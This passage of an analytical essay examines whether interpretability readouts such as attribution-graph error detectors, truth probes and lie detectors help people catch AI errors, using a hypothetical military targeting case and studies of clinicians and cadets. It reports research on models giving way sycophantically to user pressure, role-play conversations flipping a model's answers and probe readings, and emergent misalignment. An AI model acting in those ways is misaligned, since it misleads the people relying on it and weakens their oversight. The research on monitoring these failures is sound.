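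The unflagged steps are more informative. On arithmetic, only 6 of about 6,200 contain errors, roughly 1 in 1,000. A reviewer could read only the 3,800 flagged steps and still find 114 of the 120 errors. That would save a lot of work for an organisation with few people to check a large amount of machine output.

A stricter threshold would miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. About 29% of the flagged arithmetic steps were actually wrong, averaged over every share of errors the detector might catch, but the figure for Boolean problems was still below 1%. The Boolean false positive rate is also very uncertain, because the test set contained only about 50 wrong steps. Other kinds of classifier given the same measurements had rates from 69% to 100%.

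### A calibrated instrument

In this study, the researchers could not tell whether dense connections or an unusually active feature in an attribution graph indicated a right or wrong answer until they compared thousands of graphs with answers that a program had checked by doing the sums. A thermometer needs similar calibration. You can see mercury rise in an unmarked glass tube, but you can't read the temperature until someone has marked its levels in ice water and boiling water.

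The comparison supplied the two rates that the odds formula requires. On arithmetic, a flag appears on 95% of wrong steps and 37% of correct ones, so it multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.6. On Boolean problems, the multiplier is only 1.2. The study tests how well CRV ranks steps, so a score of 0.9 should not be read as a 90% chance of error. The detectors also transferred poorly between subjects, and the arithmetic detector was close to useless on word problems, so a calibration may hold only for the subject it was made on.

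On arithmetic, the mechanism did bear on whether an output was right, so the sceptic cannot claim that it never does. The operator's justification would still rest on the comparison with checked answers, and would be just as good if the graph were meaningless but predicted errors equally well. The details of the mechanism are more useful to a developer, as the two repaired sums show.

Calibrating a readout for targeting would require checking past recommendations against what was at each site. Zhao and colleagues had more than 155,000 labelled arithmetic steps because a computer can check a sum instantly, but nobody can check a building that way. Measuring the system's overall track record requires the same kind of checking, though it gives a single success rate for all recommendations. A calibrated readout could separate safer recommendations from riskier ones, which is a good reason to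 want one if the labels exist.

### Correct steps from false premises

Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, and *sound* if the premises are also true. CRV tests something close to validity. An arithmetic expression makes no claims about the world, so there is nothing else to test. A word problem might say that a shop has 12 crates, but the judge model took this as given and checked whether each step used the numbers properly.

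The information in an intelligence report can be out of date. Suppose a system estimates how many civilians live next to a target by taking the number of flats from a floor plan, 4, and multiplying by an average household of 5 to get 20. But the owner has split every flat in two since the plan was drawn, so about 40 people live there. The multiplication is correct, so a good detector should give it a low error score, and a commander weighing civilian harm against military advantage would still be working with half the true number. If the model had instead multiplied 4 by 5 and got 25, the detector might have caught that much smaller error.

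The study discarded every step after a first error, for the sound reason that such steps have no agreed label. Doing so removed the closest examples of this case in its data, where the model had calculated correctly with wrong numbers. Nobody therefore knows how CRV would score such steps, although an operator's system may produce them every day.

### Faithful to a document that is wrong

A targeting summary resembles *retrieval-augmented generation* more than an addition problem. In this method, software searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied attribution graphs to answers produced this way. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered questions that required facts from several passages, drawn from three public test sets, and another language model graded the answers. The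 researchers took 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones from each set.

The graphs of right answers tended to have longer paths and more connections, with influence spread over many nodes, while a few nodes dominated the graphs of wrong answers. The researchers trained a neural network on half of the graphs and tested it on the other half. Its predictions of whether an answer was correct were on average 11.53% more accurate than those obtained by asking the model itself. Self-assessment is an easy baseline to beat, however. Half of the test answers were also wrong by design, so the benefit could be quite different in a system that is usually right.

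Guo and colleagues then gave the model 667 questions with a mixture of helpful and distracting passages. When it answered wrongly, its early layers had processed the question less and had connected it sooner to answer words in the passages. To counter this, the researchers raised the attention among the question's words by half in the early layers and halved the attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the text the model was writing. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 correct answers. One question asked which character a certain singer played in the film *Country Strong*. The unmodified model named the singer, Tim McGraw, while the adjusted model named the character, James Canter. The gain may be smaller on other questions, because the researchers tested the remedy on the same questions in which they had found the pattern.

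The paper describes its detector as a test of faithfulness, but the labels recorded whether answers were correct. Here an answer is faithful if the document supports it, which is a different sense from the faithfulness of a graph or a chain of thought. An answer is correct if it is true. Faithful answers and correct answers are usually the same in these test sets, because the helpful passages contain the accepted answer.

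In the invented building example, an answer can easily be faithful but wrong. This happens if the ambulance service has moved in and the model retrieves the old database entry and reports a militia headquarters. A model that ignored the entry and guessed "ambulance office" would be right, but its answer would be unfaithful and nobody should rely on a guess. The graph of the faithful answer might still have all the features of a good one, including long paths, many connections and steady influence from the question.

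Teaching models to distrust documents is not a general remedy, because a recent report is usually a better guide to who occupies a building than anything the model learned in training. Halving the model's attention to that report could do harm. *When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes a method that decides how far to rely on the prompt, the retrieved documents and the model's own memory, based on what the user is asking for. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that existing methods with the opposite aim, keeping models faithful to documents, make them more likely to misinterpret what they read.

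Researchers could try to train a detector on answers drawn from false documents, with labels that record the truth. It might well learn to detect when a document conflicts with what the model learned in training, and such a conflict would be a good reason to check the document. But the detector would find no conflict if the model had learned nothing about the two-storey building in training.

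## Probes that claim to read whether a statement is true

A truth probe is simpler than CRV, which needed an attribution graph for every reasoning step. The probe only takes a weighted sum of numbers from inside the model. Researchers have also hoped it could do more than CRV, by showing whether a statement is true even when the model writes something else. With such a probe, an operator would have a score that rises when the building really is a command post.

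### How researchers train a truth probe

Researchers start with statements that people already know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run each one through the model and record the activation at one layer, usually at the last token, where the model has had the chance to combine information from the whole sentence. They then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum separates the true statements from the false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this formula:

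probability of "true" = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. For example, suppose h − μ is (2, −1) and w is (1.5, 0.5). The weighted sum is 2.5, so the probe gives the statement a 92% probability of being true. In a real model such as Llama 3.1 8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The weights define a *truth direction*, and an activation that lies further along it gets a higher score.

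The regression finds whatever distinguishes the activations for statements people have labeled true from those for statements they have labeled false. It doesn't check any statement against the facts. Researchers then hope that the same difference will appear in the activations for statements nobody has checked.

Early results were encouraging. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) used no labels and instead searched a model's activations for a direction that gives logically consistent readings for a statement and its negation. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported that a linear direction separates true from false statements and carries over to other topics and sentence structures. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) challenged such claims by testing Azaria and Mitchell's earlier,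 non-linear probes, which failed on negated statements. A probe that can handle "Paris is in France" but not "Paris is not in Australia" has presumably learned something other than truth.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed this failure more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance, the study's bar for success, on all six topics with the much more capable Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and on none with Llama 2 7B. Poulis and colleagues found that probes from the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sorted plain statements almost perfectly but got almost all the negated ones wrong, while probes from the middle layers handled both. The objection was therefore right about some probes, but it does not rule out better ones.

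### What else a probe could be tracking

"Paris is in France" is true, and the model treats it as true, meaning that it asserts the claim and relies on it. The sentence is also likely text, and users expect an honest assistant to say it. In a training set of simple facts, these four properties nearly always occur together, so a probe that tracks any one of them will sort the statements correctly.

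A rumour that appears in hundreds of reports is likely text for a language model, but it may be false. If Texas moved its government to Waco, a model would go on treating Austin as the capital. Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes capture the overlap between what is true and what people widely believe, because language models learn by imitating human writing.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, including fictional truths such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor." Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, which is good evidence that the model has some general way of representing truth. But a probe that classes both the Frodo sentence and the boiling point of water as true is detecting what counts as true within some body of text. An operator needs to know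 what is true of a real building.

### Readings that reversed during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) shows how far a probe's readings can move within one session. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting "yes". Some questions were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

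The researchers put each possible answer after the question and recorded the activation while the model processed the word "Yes" or "No". This gave them a score for the right answer and the wrong one, whichever the model would have chosen itself. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the general questions, kept the rest for testing, and summarised the results with a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

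The score is the weighted sum before σ turns it into a probability. For example, if the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe scores the wrong answers higher on balance.

In a warm-up experiment, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer, then showed it two examples. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to about 12%, and the probe's readings also reversed. The probe had perhaps learned which answer the model was supposed to give. So for the main experiments, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data and labelled them with the real answers. The new probe had to rely on something that stayed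 the same whether the instructions called for true answers or false ones.

Even this sturdier probe reversed when the researchers replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One, published earlier, was about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The readings for general facts stayed roughly the same, but in both conversations the margin for questions on the topic discussed became negative. The chakras result is easier to interpret, because people disagree about the right answers to questions about machine consciousness.

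Gemma's answers had changed in the same way. By the end of the conversation, its accuracy had fallen from 78% to zero on the questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A user who relied on the probe would have had no warning, because it was scoring the wrong answers about chakras as the factual ones.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its knowledge had not really changed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings alternated with the side it was playing. When they added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the readings moved part of the way back. Text framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings, and a story about a language model becoming conscious changed them only somewhat more.

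The 12B version of Gemma showed similar reversals, while the smaller 4B version changed little, so the problem may be worse in more capable models. The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues did not prevent the reversals, and in long conversations it often did worse than chance even on general facts. But the study used only a few conversations, most of them rather strange. Its readings were also taken after an answer was in place, so it could not show that they influence what a model says. The study is good evidence that a probe's readings can change meaning within a session, but how often this happens in ordinary work is unknown.

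### Role-play and pressure from the user

Role-play does not always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin. They scored false claims that the character would have accepted, for example that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training the model to play a character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, and the model defended them just 14% of the time when challenged. Prompting alone also changed what the model said without changing the scores much.

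The comparison was a version of the model with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. Its scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them rose by 0.28, and it defended its false claims 56% of the time.

It isn't clear why these results differ from those of the chakras experiment. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored separate statements, while the DeepMind team scored answers about a topic after the model had apparently taken a position on it over several turns. Repeated commitment to a claim might matter more than the character, but neither study tested this.

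Pressure from a user can also shift a probe's readings. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions and left it unchanged while a simulated user replied. When the user asked again and the model kept a wrong answer, the probe's score for that answer rose, by 0.32 on questions the probe had not seen in training. The score also rose when the model adopted a correct answer from the user, and it fell when the user talked the model out of a correct one. It seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept. After the user pushed wrong answers, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65 (chance is 0.5). Most of this work was exploratory, and the rise for wrong answers held up on unseen questions in only two of six models.

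A simpler method did better in the same test. Tran asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "true". Ranking answers by this probability worked as well after the pressure as before it, with an AUROC of about 0.86.

Ying and colleagues found a similar weakness when a user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and stated a preferred answer. The model sometimes dropped its original answer and agreed with the user. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely detected these cases, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Probes trained on every kind of example, including these, performed strongly. The activations apparently contained the relevant information, but a probe had to be trained on examples of this failure to detect it.

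### Lie detectors and the model's default answer

Some researchers train probes to detect lies. To test these probes, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them given in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They put the true and false answers under the same character's instructions, so that a probe could not use the instructions to tell them apart. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes from earlier work had AUROCs ranging from 0.33 to 0.90.

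One likely cause is that the probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions. In a further test, the prompt asked for a sum, with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes usually gave the wrong answer the better score.

The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions with instructions to answer falsely. It scored 0.976 with the characters and perfectly on the tests for misleading cues, although they had designed its training data with those cues in mind. They expect that other misleading cues remain.

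A probe could score perfectly on these tests without detecting whether statements are true. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, and they discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. In the remaining questions, the true answer is always the model's usual answer, so a high score shows only that a probe can recover what the model would normally say. That is useful for detecting deception, but such a probe would classify an outdated claim as honest if the model would repeat it in any role.

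### Where probes carry over and where they do not

Probes sometimes work well beyond their training data. Bao and colleagues trained theirs only on simple factual statements, but the probes still gave useful scores for trivia and exam questions. Mistakes in the prompt did not always affect their performance, which was nearly the same when three of the five worked examples before a question had wrong answers as when all five were right. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between geography, science and history for a probe that detects lies in a small Qwen model, but it used only 12 facts in each subject and warns that the probe may have learned surface patterns in the text.

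The probes by Bao and colleagues also worked on answers drawn from a passage in the prompt. But an answer counted as right in that test if it followed the passage, so a faithful summary of an outdated database entry might get a high score.

A probe doesn't need much training data. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty questions. For each one, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction. A new answer scores higher the further its activation lies along that direction. On multiple-choice science questions with Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to each answer. Armstrong and colleagues say the probe is not reliable enough to use alone.

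The direction was also specific to the task. The direction learned from science questions helped with biology and history exams but did worse than the model's own probabilities at choosing sensible endings for sentences. It gave no benefit when the model wrote free-form answers to trivia questions, a format that differed from the training examples.

Truth probes are also less reliable on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions were dependable mainly for facts a model can simply recall, and much less so for statements that required several steps, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany. "This building is an active command post" is closer to the harder kind, because it depends on who is inside, what they are doing, and whether the reports about both are recent.

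### A session full of one side's reports

In a hypothetical case, an analyst spends a morning using a language model to go through forty reports from a partner force, all of which treat a two-storey building as a militia headquarters. The model summarises the reports, answers questions based on them and repeatedly calls the building "the headquarters". The analyst then asks whether the building is an active command post. The model answers yes, and a truth probe gives that answer a score of 0.95.

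The score means that the model's activity for this answer, in this session, resembles its activity for statements that people labelled true during training. That may be because the reports support the answer, because the model has repeatedly given the same answer during the session, or because the analyst clearly expects it. None of these experiments used intelligence reports, so we can only guess how large the effect would be with them. The weak effect of fiction suggests that it might help to present the reports as the partner force's claims and keep them separate from the model's earlier output. Engineers could test this fairly easily.

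A more basic difficulty is that the model in this example has learned nothing about the building except what is in the session. Gemma had learned something about chakras before the conversation began, so the researchers could compare an earlier reading with the later one. Here, a probe designed to recover the model's default view would fail because the model has no such view. A probe that accurately read its current view would give the analyst the partner force's opinion as a score. If the reports are good, the answer is probably right, but the reports justify it and the score provides no additional justification.

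The analyst can check for this by starting a new session with reports from an independent source, or with only the partner's observations and not its conclusions. If the score changes with the partner's conclusions, the analyst has an undercutting defeater for treating it as a second opinion.

### Testing a probe on local cases

A truth probe, like any readout, needs testing against past cases with known answers. These cases should come from the unit's own sessions and include some where the reports agreed with one another but were wrong. If a unit has 200 past statements and the reports were right about 180 of them, a probe that merely followed the reports would score 90% but be wrong in all 20 cases where the unit needed it. Only those 20 cases can show whether the probe adds anything, and they are too few for a precise estimate. Testers would probably have to construct more, for example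 by giving the model one-sided reports about sites whose history they know.

In the DeepMind experiment, the probe's readings on general facts mostly held while its readings on the topic under discussion reversed. A probe could therefore pass a quick daily check on general facts and still be wrong about the building. The tests should include long sessions as well as short ones, and some in which the user has already stated a view. They should also compare the probe with simply asking the model whether its answer is true.

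### Deciding what to check first

A probe that passed such tests could still help a unit with more outputs than it can check decide which to check first. Bao and colleagues tested a similar use on trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 55% of which were correct. Their probe accepted about 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. These figures imply that, out of 100 answers, a checker who began with the 20 rejected ones would find about 16 errors, compared with about 9 in a random 20. Another 29 errors would remain among the accepted answers, so a high score would be a poor reason to skip checking an answer.

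The ordering would be least reliable in a one-sided session, where a false claim that every report repeats could score high and be placed last for review. A unit could guard against this by also checking some randomly chosen outputs with high scores, which would show whether the probe was still working. A high score would not excuse anyone from verifying a target under Article 57, so the unit could use the probe only to choose which outputs people examine first.

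The check has to bring in new information. Tran took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept when asked the same question a second time. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. One sentence from a relevant document corrected about two-thirds of the errors if it contained the answer, but only 5% if it did not. For the building, the equivalent would be a recent picture of the yard or a report from someone who has been inside.

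## Whether people shown a model's workings catch its errors

A faithful, well-calibrated readout can still fail if the operator misreads or ignores it. Most research on how people use explanations of AI advice comes from outside the armed forces. One of the most informative experiments, in 2022, gave hospital clinicians explanations much cruder than an attribution graph.

### Clinicians and a biased model

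Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the study in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey. They read nine short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without AI advice and the next six with it. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the researchers deliberately biased the model in three of those six. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the advice and 231 to see the advice alone.

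*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model most. For the biased model, they highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

Without AI advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The advice changed it by the following numbers of percentage points:

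| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased model, and Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the heatmaps were obvious and had expected clinicians to notice the fault. Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. The equivalent error in targeting would be identifying an ambulance office as a command post.

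The table also implies that a hospital system giving a mixture of accurate and biased advice does more good than harm only if the advice is biased in less than about 20% of cases (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)). With heatmaps, the limit rises to about 33%. The heatmaps may therefore have helped slightly overall, but the differences are small and could be partly due to chance.

Supporters of mechanistic explanation could fairly reply that a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the network but not what the network detected there. With a graph running from "low bone density" to "old age" to "pneumonia", clinicians could have read the fault in words. Malcom and Smith quote Jabbour as saying that the clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating, and many participants may not have understood the heatmaps. The participants were also younger than average, and specialists might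 have read the heatmaps better.

More recent writing has mostly repeated the warning. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue that a convincing explanation can lead people to follow bad advice and give them an illusion of understanding. Their article reviews arguments and reports no new trial. They also point out that asking why a system refused someone credit is different from asking why that person is a bad risk. The operator's question "why this building?" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be about the system or about the building.

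### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which appeared a few months before the JAMA article, argues that explanations so often disappoint because they improve a decision only to the extent that they help the person verify the answer.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that there is a way through, a person who doubts it has to solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can quickly see whether it crosses a wall, and has to solve the maze only if it does. The check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because a different path might work.

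Explanations like this can make even a poor system useful. In another of their examples, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly works with a system that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the system is right, they can accept its answer in those cases and do the rest themselves:

team accuracy = 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80) = 82%

Fok and Weld use the term *complementary performance* for cases where a person and a system together do better than either would alone. They tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments in which the system's advice came with explanations, and found no such gain in 21. Three more showed the gain, but it also appeared when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The five clear successes were on trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.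 Fok and Weld judged that the explanations allowed people to verify the advice in those five cases and in none of the others.

That match is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results of the experiments they classified were already public. Requiring the person and machine together to outperform either one alone is also a demanding standard that ignores smaller benefits. Still, the theory explains why the same kind of display can succeed in one task and fail in another. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. In a film review, a system might highlight praise for the special effects and call the review positive, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words did influence the output, but a reader who looked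 only at them would accept the mistake.

Fok and Weld recognise that an explanation can also help by exposing an obvious fault, as when a lung cancer model's explanation highlights something outside the lung. They expect this to be rare, because a model can be wrong for a plausible reason. Even when the fault is visible, the answer may still be right, and the person has to work it out from scratch. Jabbour's results are more discouraging than this account suggests. The heatmaps gave clinicians reason to doubt the model's grounds for its answer (an undercutting defeater), but this made little difference to their diagnoses.

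Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. A valid path through a maze is good evidence for the system's answer even if the system found that answer another way. This fits Reichenbach's view of justification. Faithfulness matters more to developers, who need to know whether a model will work on new cases.

### Two displays for the same building

Suppose engineers build two displays for the invented command-post example. The first lists the most active features, starting with "antenna", "parked vehicles" and "military headquarters". The second shows three sources, each with a date and link: the recent satellite image, the log of radio transmissions and the database entry.

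The first display would look the same if the ambulance service had moved in. The second shows that the only source naming the militia is four years old and that the two recent sources are equally consistent with an ambulance office. It doesn't reveal who is inside, but the operator can see that nobody has verified the target and can ask for a new picture of the yard.

A designer could combine the displays so that selecting "antenna" opens the part of the dated photograph that activated the feature. The operator could then see in a few seconds whether the network had misclassified water tanks as antennas.

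Some parts of the decision will remain hard to verify whatever the display shows. Fok and Weld point out that nobody can check a prediction about whether a prisoner will reoffend, because the events have not happened yet. Someone can investigate whether a building is a headquarters today, but an attack's expected military advantage and civilian harm are partly forecasts.

### What the ELIA study measured

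Researchers have begun to test whether non-specialists can understand circuit displays. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) built a web application that shows how a 7-billion-parameter language model, OLMo-2, processes a prompt. One page has an attribution graph, and the others show which input words mattered and what kind of task the model's activity resembles. A second AI model writes a plain-language explanation of each chart.

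Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the application for about an hour, rated it and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the application reduced barriers to understanding. The scores fit that conclusion, but with so few students and nearly all of them close to full marks, the study could hardly have detected a difference between novices and experts.

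The application also checks its written explanations against the underlying data. Between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of explanation. The model that wrote the explanations also judged some of the claims, although fixed rules constrained its judgments.

The study measured how well people understood the displays and how easy they found them to use, but not whether the displays helped anyone decide if the model's answer was right. A student could correctly identify the features that led a model to "Austin" without knowing whether Austin was still the capital of Texas. None of these experiments on clinicians or students shows how an attribution graph or a probe score would affect an operator's accuracy.

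In a fairly simple trial, researchers could give operators a set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and randomly assign each operator to see the recommendations alone or with a graph, a probe score or links to the sources. They would count how many wrong recommendations each group caught and how many right ones it rejected. Some errors should come from the network's computation and others from outdated records. The probe group would be especially interesting because a probe score resembles the confidence scores that worked as well as explanations in three of Fok and Weld's results.

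### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Experiments with military tasks have mostly studied how far people follow advice when they know little about its source. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After they answered, a human analyst or an AI system usually offered a recommendation, which was right half the time, and they could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

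People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But some changes were correct, and among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of correct changes rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

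Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. In harder rounds, with less time or less of the aircraft visible, people changed their answers three or four percentage points more often. The experiment can't show how much of that increase was due to time pressure alone.

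Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

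They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that the cadets' training had not made them more willing to accept good advice. That figure is doubtful. The paper describes the analysis as limited to trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. With two possible answers and advice that is right at random, this should leave about half the trials, or roughly 260 for the cadets, but the analysis includes 516, nearly all of them. Many people counted as rejecting correct advice had therefore probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The figures for following wrong advice avoid this problem because they count only people who changed their answers.

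Rejecting good advice can be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. Military training may have helped, but the cadets also took the test three years after the civilians and had been much more accurate during practice (77% against 52%). In the combined analysis, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so it would be premature to credit the cadets' education in AI.

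Neither experiment told people how the AI system worked. But the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested. That was sensible given what they knew, although that adviser was no more accurate in the experiment than the other one. A unit that relies on such a description would need the actual test results.

In the easier rounds, people could also check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide to its wings and tail. Jabbour's clinicians had X-rays and laboratory results, but these settled the diagnosis much less clearly. Judging who occupies a building is probably closer to the clinicians' task.

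### Reliance when there is little time

Fok and Weld describe two standards for judging whether someone has relied too much on AI advice. Under *outcome-graded reliance*, accepting advice is a mistake whenever the advice turns out to be wrong. Under *strategy-graded reliance*, it is a mistake only if the person had no reason to expect the system to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, accepting the system's advice is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld prefer the second standard, which resembles the legal rule against judging commanders by hindsight.

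High accuracy can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors by following automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. They also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs prompt people to question the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes could easily be too demanding, and a four-box diagram might be too simple.

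The order in which people see information probably also matters. Fok and Weld report that an explanation can anchor people who see it before forming their own judgment. The aircraft experiments required people to answer first, and targeting software could likewise ask the operator for an initial assessment before showing the recommendation. It could also present evidence for and against each possible classification without recommending one. Both approaches take time and effort, which operators may not have when a system produces recommendations faster than anyone can examine them.

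Verification takes time, even with a good display. In seven seconds, an operator might read the date on a database entry but could not study three sources or follow a graph. A short warning such as "only source naming the militia is four years old" might be more useful in that time, provided the operator is free to wait for a new picture.

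## Project Maven and reliance on tested performance

Some philosophers would say that the cadets were right to give more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested, and that an operator who has good test results for a system needs no explanation of its mechanism. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to find objects in images and propose targets, is a good test of this view because armed forces have used it since 2017 and some of its results are public.

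### The argument from medicine

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended relying on tested performance in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. London argues that medical theories about mechanism are often incomplete or wrong, so a doctor who insists on an explanation may pass over something that works better. He takes from Aristotle the idea that when our knowledge of causes is this uncertain, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it.

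Juan Durán and his co-authors call their version *computational reliabilism*. It builds on the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a computer simulation is such a process: formal checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results survive changed assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. None requires anyone to follow the computation. Durán and Jongsma extended the argument to medical AI in 2021. They write that reliability can justify a physician in believing a result, but that the physician must still deliberate about whether to act on it.

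*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case from the 1990s that counts against relying on test results alone. Researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the rule to send them home would have endangered them. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned something similar that they couldn't read.

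London could reply that they had run the wrong test. The records showed how patients fared under existing care, but the hospital wanted to know what would happen if it changed that care. A trial of the actual use would have exposed the danger. This is a fair reply, but somebody has to think of running that trial, and reading the rule was a much easier way to learn that they needed one.

Reliabilism also depends on someone having tested the model. Huang and Grote describe a division of labour in which experts produce the evidence through validation, audits and monitoring after release, and everyone else is entitled to assurance that it exists. They place the burden of proof on developers and the institutions that use the model. There is little public evidence of this kind for Maven.

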